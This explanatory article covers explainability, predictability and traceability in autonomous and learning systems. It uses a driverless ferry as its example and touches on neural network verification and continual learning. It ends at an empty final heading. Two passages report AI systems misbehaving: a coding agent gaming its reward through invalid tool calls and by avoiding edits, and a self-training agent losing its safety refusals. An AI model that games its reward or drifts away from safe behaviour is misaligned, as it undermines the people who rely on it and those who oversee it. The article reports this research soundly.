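# Explainability and Predictability of Autonomous Systems That Learn in Use or Are Often Updated, and Traceability as a Remedy

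## What explainability, predictability and traceability mean for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions for a time without a human deciding each one. Examples include driverless cars, crewless vessels, some air defence weapons and software agents that work through long tasks on a computer. The people who build, operate, investigate and regulate these systems want to know why a system did something (explainability), what it will do next (predictability) and how a particular decision came about step by step (traceability). A system can have one of these properties and lack the others, so they should not be treated as a single property such as "transparency".

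The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) studies autonomous weapons because of its role in the law of armed conflict, but its description of an autonomous system in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) also fits civilian machines. An autonomous system is a closed loop in which sensors take in information about the surroundings, control software processes it, and the machine acts on the result without further human intervention. Such a system need not be intelligent. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) define autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals and intelligence as its ability to work out the best way to achieve them. They also advise against looking at the AI component alone, because a system's real-world behaviour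 comes from its sensors, software, moving parts and control interfaces together.

An imaginary ferry carries passengers across a harbour with nobody at the helm. A neural network, the detector, marks objects in each camera image and labels them as boats, buoys, kayaks or swimmers. A tracker links the marks from one image to the next and estimates where each object is heading. A route planner then picks a course and speed using rules that engineers wrote, and a motor controller turns that choice into thruster commands. A supervisor in a control room ashore watches over a data link and can take over. The review *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) is part of a real German project on an autonomous ferry that explains its own behaviour.

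### How a network learns, and when it stops

A neural network is a very large mathematical function. The ferry's detector turns the numbers that make up an image into other numbers: the position of each object, a label, and a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network favours that label. What the function computes depends on its parameters, of which there may be many millions, and nobody sets them by hand. Developers usually start from random values and gather images in which people have already marked the boats and swimmers. They run an image through the network, compare the output with the marks, and calculate a single number, the loss, which is larger the worse the match. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The training program then moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

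$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is one parameter, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small step size that the developers choose. If a parameter is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new value is 0.48. The program repeats this over many images until the loss stops falling, and the developers check the network on images not used in training.

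Training gives the engineers a detector that works, but it consists of a long list of numbers. The route planner may contain a line that tells the ferry to give way to a vessel on its starboard side, and an engineer can read that line, but no single number in the detector can be read as a rule that kayaks are long and low. A system is called a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a literature review, attributes this opacity to the interaction between data with very many dimensions, the algorithms that process it, and the way those algorithms change as they learn. The review also reports wide agreement that some black boxes are more opaque than others. A part can also be a black box because its supplier keeps its workings secret.

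Developers often install a frozen model, which is a network whose parameters are fixed. If the ferry's detector is frozen, it will give the same image the same scores in June as in May, provided the rest of the software and hardware stays the same. With online learning, the system keeps learning while in use, so its behaviour depends on what it has encountered. An update is a new version of software or a model that a developer installs on a system already in use. It might contain a retrained detector or one altered line in the planner.

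Online learning and updates are easy to confuse because both can draw on experience from operation. Suppose the ferry company sends a month of harbour video to the developer, who retrains the detector ashore and installs the result. This is an update, and the model on board is frozen both before and after it. It would be online learning if the detector adjusted its own parameters between crossings.

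### Explainability

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give people true and understandable reasons for what a system did. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four earlier definitions of an explanation and merged them into one. They define an explanation as information that helps a representative member of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. Whether a system is explainable therefore depends on the audience, the context and the goal. When the ferry stops in mid-harbour, a passenger may only need to know that there was a swimmer ahead, but a technician who suspects a fault needs the detector's scores, the tracker's estimates and the rule that the planner applied.

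The merged definition does not require explanations to be true, and a false but reassuring one can make a person feel that they understand. Leue and colleagues therefore proposed adding the correctness of explanations to the definitions. Correctness is a matter of degree, though. As Beyer and colleagues point out, explanations have to balance completeness against comprehensibility, and a useful one simplifies. A full list of the multiplications behind one detection would be true and complete, but almost nobody could use it. How much an explanation can leave out before it misleads is a matter of judgement. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 publications on self-explaining systems and found no formal or customary standard for evaluating them.

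Engineers can explain a part by building it so that its workings are readable, as with the ferry's rules, or by studying the finished part from outside. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the second approach on a simulated car whose neural controller learned to avoid collisions. Without access to the controller's internals, the method looks for explanations that can be used both to avoid an outcome and to reproduce it. An engineer can learn a good deal about a crash this way and still not know how the network arrives at its steering commands.

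### Predictability

Predictability is the degree to which people can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, judge it by whether people could foresee an outcome at the time of deployment, regardless of whether the outcome followed logically from the system's workings. A good outcome can also be unpredictable, as when a ferry makes an odd but safe detour that its supervisor did not expect.

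The ICRC distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, it is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task. In the broad sense, it is knowing what will result from switching the system on. Reliability is a separate measure of how often the system fails. An anti-personnel landmine illustrates these differences. It can be highly reliable, and it is predictable in the narrow sense because it detonates when anything over a certain weight presses on it. It is unpredictable in the broad sense because whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. The mine also shows that a system can be explainable without being predictable in the broad sense. The explanation after a detonation is short, true and easy to understand, but having it beforehand would not have made it possible to identify the victim.

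Because much of the uncertainty comes from the surroundings, people can make a system more predictable by restricting its use, without understanding it any better. The ICRC recommends limits on the task, area, environment and duration of use. A ferry that crosses one harbour in daylight is easier to predict than the same ferry on an open coast, even though both trips rely on the same neural network, which no one has interpreted.

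Predictability also depends on what people are trying to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) focuses on predicting measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, which often means predicting rates. If the ferry's detector missed 4 of 1,000 kayaks in tests (an invented figure), the developer can expect it to miss roughly 4 of the next 1,000 in similar conditions. Insurers rely on this kind of predictability, but it gives the supervisor no way to know which kayaks the detector will miss.

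### Traceability

Engineers applied the word "traceability" to requirements, parts and documents long before they applied it to AI, and the older senses remain in the standards. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents help to write, collects several of them. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 concerns how far one can establish relationships between items, especially when one precedes another, as a requirement precedes the test that checks it. A security control from the US standards agency NIST concerns tracing an action to the person or entity on whose behalf it was taken.

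Definitions of traceability written for AI cover more of a system's operation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises Singh, Cobbe and Norval's idea of "decision provenance", which also involves following data across organisational boundaries to establish what went into a decision, what kind of decision it was and what followed from it. For the ferry, this would include the firm that supplied the training images and the company that runs the data link.

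A ferry could meet some of these definitions and a reviewer might still be unable to explain an accident. A version number, for example, identifies the ferry's software release but does not help explain why it turned to port at a particular moment. To explain that, a reviewer needs to follow the decision from input through each intermediate step to action. This ability might be called logic-flow traceability, a descriptive phrase with no standard definition. A decision trace is the stored record that makes it possible for one decision.

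A record of what happened also doesn't settle whether an action was justified, so somebody still has to judge that. *From Traceability to Justifiability* makes this its main complaint, because the standards' definitions reach towards justification.

### One property without the others

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI, Holland Michel (2020) discusses two requirements for an AI system. It should do what people expect (predictability), and it should do so for intelligible reasons (understandability). Understandability is a little wider than explainability because it covers the person who has to understand as well as the reasons given. According to a later summary he wrote with Spazian and colleagues, neither quality is static or universally measurable, and both depend on the environment and on the user's capacity to understand the system. A weapon can therefore become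 less predictable and less understandable with no change to its code, because a different unit uses it in a different place.

A system can meet either of his two requirements without meeting the other. The ferry's detector may perform so consistently in tests that the supervisor knows what it will do with a large boat in clear weather, even though nobody can say which features of the image it relies on. The landmine is the opposite case, as is a ferry that stops because its detector mistook low sun on a wet buoy for a swimmer. Engineers might establish that cause beyond doubt a week later, but no one would have predicted the stop.

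A system can be traceable without being explainable or predictable. Suppose the ferry passes close to a kayak at dusk without slowing. The decision trace holds the camera image, a "kayak" score of 0.31, the tracker's rule to ignore anything under 0.50, the planner's empty list of obstacles and the unchanged thruster command. A reviewer can follow every step and see that the planner didn't slow the ferry because its list of obstacles was empty. But the trace doesn't explain why the kayak scored 0.31, and the reviewer can't use it to predict what the next kayak will score in bad light.

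Some experimental evidence also suggests that an explanation can affect how predictable a system feels without affecting how well people predict it. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed 200 online workers twenty short restaurant reviews with a simple program's verdict on each, positive or negative. The workers then guessed the program's verdicts on new sentences and rated how predictable it felt. Some saw how much each word had counted towards the verdict, as a heatmap or a bar chart, and others saw no explanation. Two further groups got versions of the program with random noise in its word scores. Heatmaps made the program feel more predictable than bar charts did, though both carried the same information, but the format had no detectable effect on how often people guessed correctly. Noise reduced the share of correct guesses but did not change how predictable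 the program felt.

Explanations might still help people predict a system. The displays showed the weight of each word but not the direction of its effect, and a study with 25 people in each group could have missed a modest benefit. The plain correlation between how well people felt they could predict the system and how accurately they did so was only 0.05, though a more flexible statistical model found a moderate association. Still, an operator's confidence that they can predict a system seems to be poor evidence that they can.

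### Who needs which

The developer needs explanations to make repairs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that opacity makes failures harder to diagnose. It treats unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate problems. Before a release, the developer also needs predictions, mostly of rates.

Predictability matters most to the operator, who has to judge when to step in. An accurate explanation given after a collision comes too late to help the ferry's supervisor prevent it. The ICRC observes that supervising a machine requires knowledge of how the system will behave, awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working means of taking control.

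An investigator starts from the trace and tries to explain what the system did. According to Spazian and colleagues, a review after the use of a weapon has to establish why the system behaved as it did and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects. The second question depends on how predictable the system was at the time, so the investigator must know what those people could have known then about the version they were using.

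Regulators have to decide whether to allow a system before anything has gone wrong, and then keep checking it. In a working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) treats adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act relies instead on traceability, requiring providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging so that regulators can verify whether a system operated as intended. The first international safety code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes it as non-mandatory and limited to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, so it does not cover passenger ferries.

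These needs are hard to meet because the systems are technically complex, continue to learn in use, and are updated frequently. The proposed remedies are decision traces, methods for inspecting the learned parts, retesting after a change, and training operators in how a new version behaves.

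## Why technical complexity limits explanation and prediction

If the ferry company froze the detector, installed no updates and never replaced a camera, the ferry in its fifth year would be the same, apart from wear, as the one the developer tested. Its behaviour would still be hard to explain and predict, because nobody can read the detector's parameters as rules, an error in one component can cause a different error in the next, and a harbour presents more combinations of circumstances than anyone can test.

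### A function with no rule to read

Taken one at a time, the operations in a neural network are simple. Many networks consist of layers of small units called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its parameters and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

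For any one image, some units are on (they pass on a positive number) and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network amounts to a sum in which each pixel has a fixed weight. An engineer could write out this sum to show exactly how the image got its score. A slightly different image can switch some units on or off, and then a different sum applies. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, although many of them never occur. The detector therefore contains rules of a kind, but there are far too many to read, and they refer to pixels rather than to objects such as kayaks.

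Ordinary software can be enormous too, but programmers write it in pieces whose purpose they know. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, contrast this with machine learning, where developers usually train a component as a whole and don't expect its parts to have separate meanings. Interpretability methods may eventually extract rules from very large networks, but Harel and colleagues expect those rules to relate to the network's workings quite differently from the way source code relates to machine code. A compiler produces machine code from source code, whereas the extracted rules would be an after-the-fact summary of the network.

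Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that build AI systems. A development lead at a large vehicle company said that engineers could analyse what the network decided, but that its complexity made it hard to explain directly why it had made a particular decision.

### How an error travels

Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, estimate that a driverless car may have to complete the cycle from sensing to action about every tenth of a second. Each component works from the output of the one before, so a planner can respond correctly to an inaccurate picture of the car's surroundings.

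For example, suppose a kayak is crossing ahead of the imaginary ferry from right to left. For simplicity, the camera takes one image per second. The tracker ignores detections with scores under 0.50 and deletes any object that the detector misses twice in a row.

| Second | Score for "kayak" | Tracker | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | Kayak moving left | Pass behind it, on the right |
| 2 | 0.41 | First miss, keeps the kayak | No change |
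| 3 | 0.38 | Second miss, deletes the kayak | Return to the direct course |
| 4 | 0.66 | New object, assumed to be still | Pass it on the left |

The motor controller then turns the ferry left, into the kayak's path. By this time the detector is working again, and no component has violated its rules. The tracker deletes objects after two misses because the ferry would otherwise keep avoiding reflections that had already vanished. It treats a new object as stationary because it needs several images to estimate a speed. With a complete trace, a reviewer could reconstruct the sequence, but the developer would have had trouble predicting it from tests of each component.

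Part of the difficulty is that the developer can't work out from the detector's error rate alone how often it will miss the same object in consecutive images. Suppose it misses a visible kayak in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, two particular images in a row would both be misses only 1% of the time. But consecutive images show the same kayak in the same light, so one miss makes another more likely, and the true figure could be anything up to 10%. The ferry's own movements make prediction harder still, because every turn changes what the camera records next.

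Errors can also cancel out or stay hidden. Harel and colleagues imagine testing a factory delivery vehicle with two posts set slightly further apart than its width. The vehicle drives between them and appears to pass the test, but it may have mistaken one of the posts for something else. A tester who watches only the vehicle's movements would predict that it will also handle the next pair of posts, and might be wrong. Harel and colleagues therefore want test environments that also report what the vehicle perceived.

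### More combinations than anyone can test

Engineers could try to avoid these problems by testing the whole ferry in every situation it might meet. Suppose they list 20 conditions, each of which is either present or absent: rain, fog, low sun, a wet lens, a swimmer, a kayak, a sailing boat, a strong current and so on. The number of combinations is

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

At ten minutes each, the trials would take about twenty years without a break. Each further condition doubles the number of combinations, so 40 conditions give more than a trillion.

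Testers can partly reduce this problem. Eight well-chosen trials are enough to cover every combination of presence and absence for any two conditions, and many faults need only two conditions to trigger them. These trials could still miss a fault that needs fog, a wet lens and a kayak together. Simulation also helps, since running a million simulated trials is realistic. The company can also restrict the service to rule out some conditions. Each one it rules out halves the number of combinations, so ruling out five of the 20 would leave 32,768.

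But the yes-or-no list is a simplification, because fog varies in density, a kayak can be anywhere, and the order of events matters. The list also contains only the conditions somebody thought of. Harel and colleagues ask whether a valet-parking robot would notice a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath it, and what it would do if a person chased it, shouting. They attribute the unpredictability of such systems to people's limited control over the surroundings, new objects and events, and the exponential growth in combinations. More computing power helps testers handle the combinations, but it doesn't help them find the conditions missing from the list.

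### Equal scores, different behaviour

Some of the uncertainty comes from training. Many different settings of a network's parameters can fit the training images equally well, just as the equation $x + y = 10$ has many solutions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the usual kind. Chance may determine which of these models the developer gets.

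In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers of the same type, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training runs differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. The models were almost equally accurate on the standard test, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on altered versions of the test photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test did not reliably indicate how well it would do on the altered photographs.

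The size of the effect depended on the alteration. When only the brightness changed, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. It was 0.2 points on a separate collection of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings. Yet any two of the 50 models disagreed, on average, on 51% of the images in that collection, compared with 16% on the standard test. Models with similar overall scores can therefore disagree on many individual cases. A larger type of model, trained on far more data, varied less on pixelated photographs but more on ones with altered contrast. These models date from 2020, and the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

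For the ferry, this limits what a good test result can predict. Suppose the developer trains two detectors, and each misses 4 of 1,000 kayaks on clear days. These scores give no reason to prefer either detector, yet one may be much worse than the other in fog. Testing in fog would reveal the difference, but only if the developer thinks to do it.

### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Imagine a network with a single ReLU that sets the ferry's speed in knots from the distance $d$, in metres, to the nearest obstacle:

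$$\text{speed} = 0.1 \times \max(0,\ d - 40)$$

The developer wants to prove that the ferry stops for anything within 30 metres. For every distance from 0 to 30, $d - 40$ is negative, so the unit is off and the speed is zero. This single case covers infinitely many distances. To prove that the speed stays below 3 knots at any distance up to 60 metres, the developer has to consider two cases. Up to 40 metres, the unit is off and the speed is zero. Between 40 and 60 metres, the unit is on and the speed is at most 2 knots, so the speed stays below 3 knots in both cases.

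Verification scales badly because each unit may need to be split into two cases, so $n$ units may produce $2^n$ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every instance. The paper's method, also called Reluplex, looks for an input that would violate the property and splits a unit only when it has to. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

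"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports a test of its verification method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system's developers had used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to turn sensor readings into advice. The prototype replaced it with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network had 300 ReLUs. Its inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scored five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the points tested.

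Katz and colleagues proved for 42 of the networks that they would never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They proved another property for 41 networks and ran out of time on four, using about 110 hours of computing in total. They also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's, a fault that developers could correct by retraining. The usefulness of a proof depends on which property people choose to prove. A further property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property too strict.

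Verification tools have improved a great deal since then, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that the competition used 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets for the next competition. Three of those tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of these problems. It also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

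Proofs about image networks are much narrower. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe a dangerous encounter in numbers, but nobody can write a formula for every image that contains a kayak. Researchers usually start from one photograph and check whether the output stays correct when the pixels change slightly. A successful proof for one photograph of a kayak therefore doesn't cover the next kayak. For an object detector, the closest match to the ferry's, the winning tool proved 66 of 72 such properties. However, the tool's own team had proposed these problems, and they used a much smaller version of the network and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. In a set of 45 problems on traffic signs, the same tool found violations in 36, and no tool proved a single property.

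Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Verification helps with prediction, but a proof that a network will behave in a certain way doesn't explain why it does.

### The case for a new engineering foundation

Harel and colleagues conclude that autonomous systems lack an engineering foundation, meaning shared methods, languages and tools for showing in advance that a system is trustworthy. They identify three gaps: engineers can't adequately specify what the system should do, can't faithfully simulate its behavior among people and other machines, and have little guidance on combining learned components with conventional ones.

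The first gap is easy to underestimate. An employer who replaces a cleaner with a robot would have to specify which objects it may move, what counts as dirt and how much risk of breakage is acceptable. Goals can also conflict. If a passenger falls ill on a ferry in fog, the ferry should both hurry and slow down, and its owners may be unable to say beforehand how it should weigh the two. Harel and colleagues therefore maintain that many of the difficulties would remain even if researchers solved every open problem with neural networks, including explanation and proof.

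Rueß (2022) similarly argues in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that established safety engineering covers deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings and usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, as with an aircraft autopilot. Sifakis and Harel add that formal methods can't verify a whole autonomous system, so simulation and testing are the only realistic way to assess one.

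Harel and colleagues acknowledge that insurance and the courts might allow companies to deploy such systems with existing methods, before a new foundation exists, and that some people think the benefits justify the risks. Companies have since put driverless taxis on city streets, relying largely on testing and on statistics from miles driven, so a new foundation has not proved necessary for deployment. The argument for one is stronger as a claim about what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service, particularly in situations too rare to show up in the statistics.

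### Could engineers use models simple enough to read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed a more direct solution in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. If a separate explanation matched a black box in every case, she reasoned, it could replace the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and people may not know when. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts consult.

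That example uses a few facts that each mean something by themselves, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. Engineers have found opaque models hardest to avoid in perception, and Sifakis and Harel call neural networks the best current technology for it. Rudin applied her argument to images too. She pointed to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, and that are almost as accurate as ordinary networks. A person can judge whether the matching parts make sense, but a neural network still computes how similar they are, so the process remains partly opaque.

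The 2026 verification competition offers some evidence on a related trade-off, between accuracy and ease of proof. One of its problem sets used small image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. One network, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% of the test images would stay correctly classified under any such change. When the same design was trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it classified 57.2% correctly, and the provable share for these larger changes was 35.5%. These figures show that training for stronger guarantees about perception can greatly reduce accuracy, but they don't refute Rudin, because a network that is easier to verify is not necessarily easier to read.

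Other developers give up functions instead. A development lead at a small healthcare software company told Vakkuri and colleagues that the team had cut some of the system's functions to make it more predictable, and had so far been able to explain all its faulty results. A ferry company could do something similar by keeping the learned part small. Harel and colleagues suggest this kind of division for cars, with a network to read traffic signs and a written rule to obey a known speed limit. The ferry already has a learned detector and a readable planner, so Rudin's advice is easiest to follow in the planner. The division is harder to maintain when the right method depends on the situation. A written rule may be enough to keep a car in its lane on a clean road, but a road covered in sand may need a network, and the component that recognises the sand may well be another network.

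## How learning during operation changes a system after approval

A frozen detector is hard to interpret and test, but it remains the detector that the developer tested. If the imaginary ferry goes on learning after an authority has approved it, the test results describe an earlier version of it, and how far the present one differs depends on what it has encountered since. In almost all applications, developers of neural networks avoid this by freezing the network before people use it (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*). But a system with fixed parameters can still change its behaviour through changes to its rules or its memory.

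### Four kinds of change

A machine changes most directly when it adjusts its own parameters. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with weight plates fixed to two of its legs, which altered how the legs swung and landed. The network controlling the robot's movements then adjusted its parameters on board during four minutes of walking, and no engineer chose the new values. The robot's average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7.

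Other systems learn by rewriting their own rules. A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own structure or behaviour in response. Its developers record the expected effect of each adaptation, but *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) explains that some adaptations do not have that effect, so the software can learn from the live system and correct what the developers recorded. In *Explainable Self-Learning Self-Adaptive Systems*, Klös (2019) describes rules that each contain a condition, an action and an effect expected within a certain time. On the ferry, one rule might be to slow down by two knots in strong wind, with the ferry expected back on course within 30 seconds. If the records show that this works at high tide but not at low tide, the software splits the rule in two. An engineer can read the new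 rules, and Klös's system stores the original rule and the evidence that led to the change.

The behavior of an agent built on a language model can change without any change to its parameters or rules. The model's output depends on all the text it receives, which may include notes from earlier tasks or messages from other agents as well as the current request. If the notes change, the same model can respond differently to the same request.

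Finally, a company can collect data from many machines or users and retrain the model centrally. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor does this with its coding agent, Composer. Cursor turns users' reactions into a training signal, recalculates the model's parameters, tests the result and can release a new version as often as every five hours. These are updates rather than online learning, but each one depends on how people used the previous version.

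### Why a learning system depends on its history

When a network learns in use, its parameters can change by the same update rule as in training. Each parameter's new value is its old value minus the step size times the slope of the loss. But the loss now comes from the latest case the machine encounters, rather than from cases the developers chose.

Suppose the ferry's planner has one learned number, $w$, the distance in metres at which it passes small boats. It starts at 100. Whenever the ferry sees two other vessels pass each other, it measures the distance $d$ between them and treats that as the local custom. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-d)^2$, its slope is $w-d$, and with a step size of 0.1 the rule becomes

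$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - 0.1\,(w_{\text{old}} - d)$$

Each observation therefore moves the passing distance by one tenth of the gap. The company puts one ferry in a narrow harbour where vessels pass at 60 m, and an identical one in a wide harbour where they pass at 140 m. The distance on the narrow-harbour ferry falls to 96 m after one encounter and 92.4 m after two. After $n$ encounters at the same distance $d$, it is

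$$w_n = d + (100 - d) \times 0.9^n$$

Since $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.35, after ten encounters this ferry passes a kayak at about 74 m and the other at about 126 m. Both left the yard with the same software and approval, but their passing distances now differ by about 52 m.

The order of events also matters. A ferry that meets five pairs of vessels at 60 m and then five at 140 m ends with a passing distance of about 107 m. If it meets the same pairs in the opposite order, it ends at about 93 m, because recent cases count for more. So to predict what a learning ferry will do next month, the developer has to predict what it will meet before then, and roughly in what order. After an accident, an investigator can't work out from the software version what passing distance the ferry was using. Even with a stored value of 74 m, the investigator can't tell how the ferry arrived at it, because many different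 histories lead to the same number.

This example is easier than most because each step moves the number part of the way towards a distance the ferry has observed. The number therefore always stays between its starting value and the most extreme distance observed, and engineers can rely on that limit without knowing the history. No such simple limit applies to a network with millions of shared parameters, where learning from one image can change the response to quite different images.

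### Feedback loops

A learning system can keep changing even in unchanging surroundings, because its actions affect what it learns from. Dohare and colleagues note this about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its parameters according to the rewards it receives.

The ferry could get into a loop of this kind if it learned from boats passing the ferry itself. Suppose local skippers watch how closely the ferry passes them and come 10 m closer on their next pass. The observed distance is then always $w - 10$, so each encounter lowers the passing distance by one metre. After 60 encounters it has fallen from 100 m to 40 m and is still falling. The guarantee about the range no longer helps, because the ferry's own behaviour shifts the range. A test with recorded traffic wouldn't reveal the problem, because recorded boats don't react to the ferry.

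Cursor had two real problems of this sort with Composer, an agent that issues commands, or tool calls, to read files and run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so an invalid call never led to a penalty, and Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer could also be penalised for bad edits to users' code but not for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

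Jackson and colleagues think this behaviour is a greater risk when a model learns from real use than in simulation, but also easier to catch, because users who want to get something done will react badly. That seems plausible for code, where a programmer soon notices a missing edit. Ferry passengers would be much less likely to notice a clearance shrinking from 100 m to 90 m.

### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn

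The update rule reduces the error on the latest case and contains no term for earlier ones. Suppose the ferry uses the same learned distance for kayaks and tankers. Ten encounters with kayaks at 60 m will then reduce the clearance it gives a tanker to 74 m, even though it has met no tankers in the meantime. In a neural network, most parameters are used for many tasks, so new learning can ruin old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, and it still affects large language models.

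*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that operates a computer and had trained itself further on tasks chosen to address its own recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions of the kind it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided clicking on phishing sites. In a separate test, the researchers ran 200 steps of self-training on two language models and checked their safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the models were generating their own training tasks and nobody was trying to make them less safe. A brief round of safety training after self-training raised another model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was below its original level.

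IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three common ways to reduce forgetting: mixing old data with the new, limiting changes to parameters that matter for earlier tasks, and adding capacity for new skills. All three require someone to decide which old skills to protect.

A network can also have the opposite problem and become worse at learning anything new, which Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity. They gave networks a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories of photographs. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so falling accuracy would mean that the networks were learning less well. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model, which only adds up weighted pixels, or worse.

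The researchers saw a more severe failure in a simulated ant-shaped robot learning to walk. Even with floor friction held constant, its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Most of the network's units had become dormant. If a ReLU unit, for example, outputs zero for every input, small changes to its parameters do not affect the output, so their slopes are zero and the update rule does not change them.

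Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss by continually resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random values. This randomness makes a system less predictable, since two ferries with identical histories could learn different things.

Later work suggests that larger networks postpone the problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. At intervals, they measured how efficiently a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it less efficiently, but the decline began later in larger models. By their fitted formula, doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, and a model with a billion parameters would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word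 or part of one). The losses were fairly small, however, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the problem is less serious when conditions change gradually, as they often would in a harbour. Still, a developer relying on a ferry's ability to adapt would have to test its learning over roughly its full service life, because a short trial might end before the decline begins.

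### Agents that change while their parameters stay fixed

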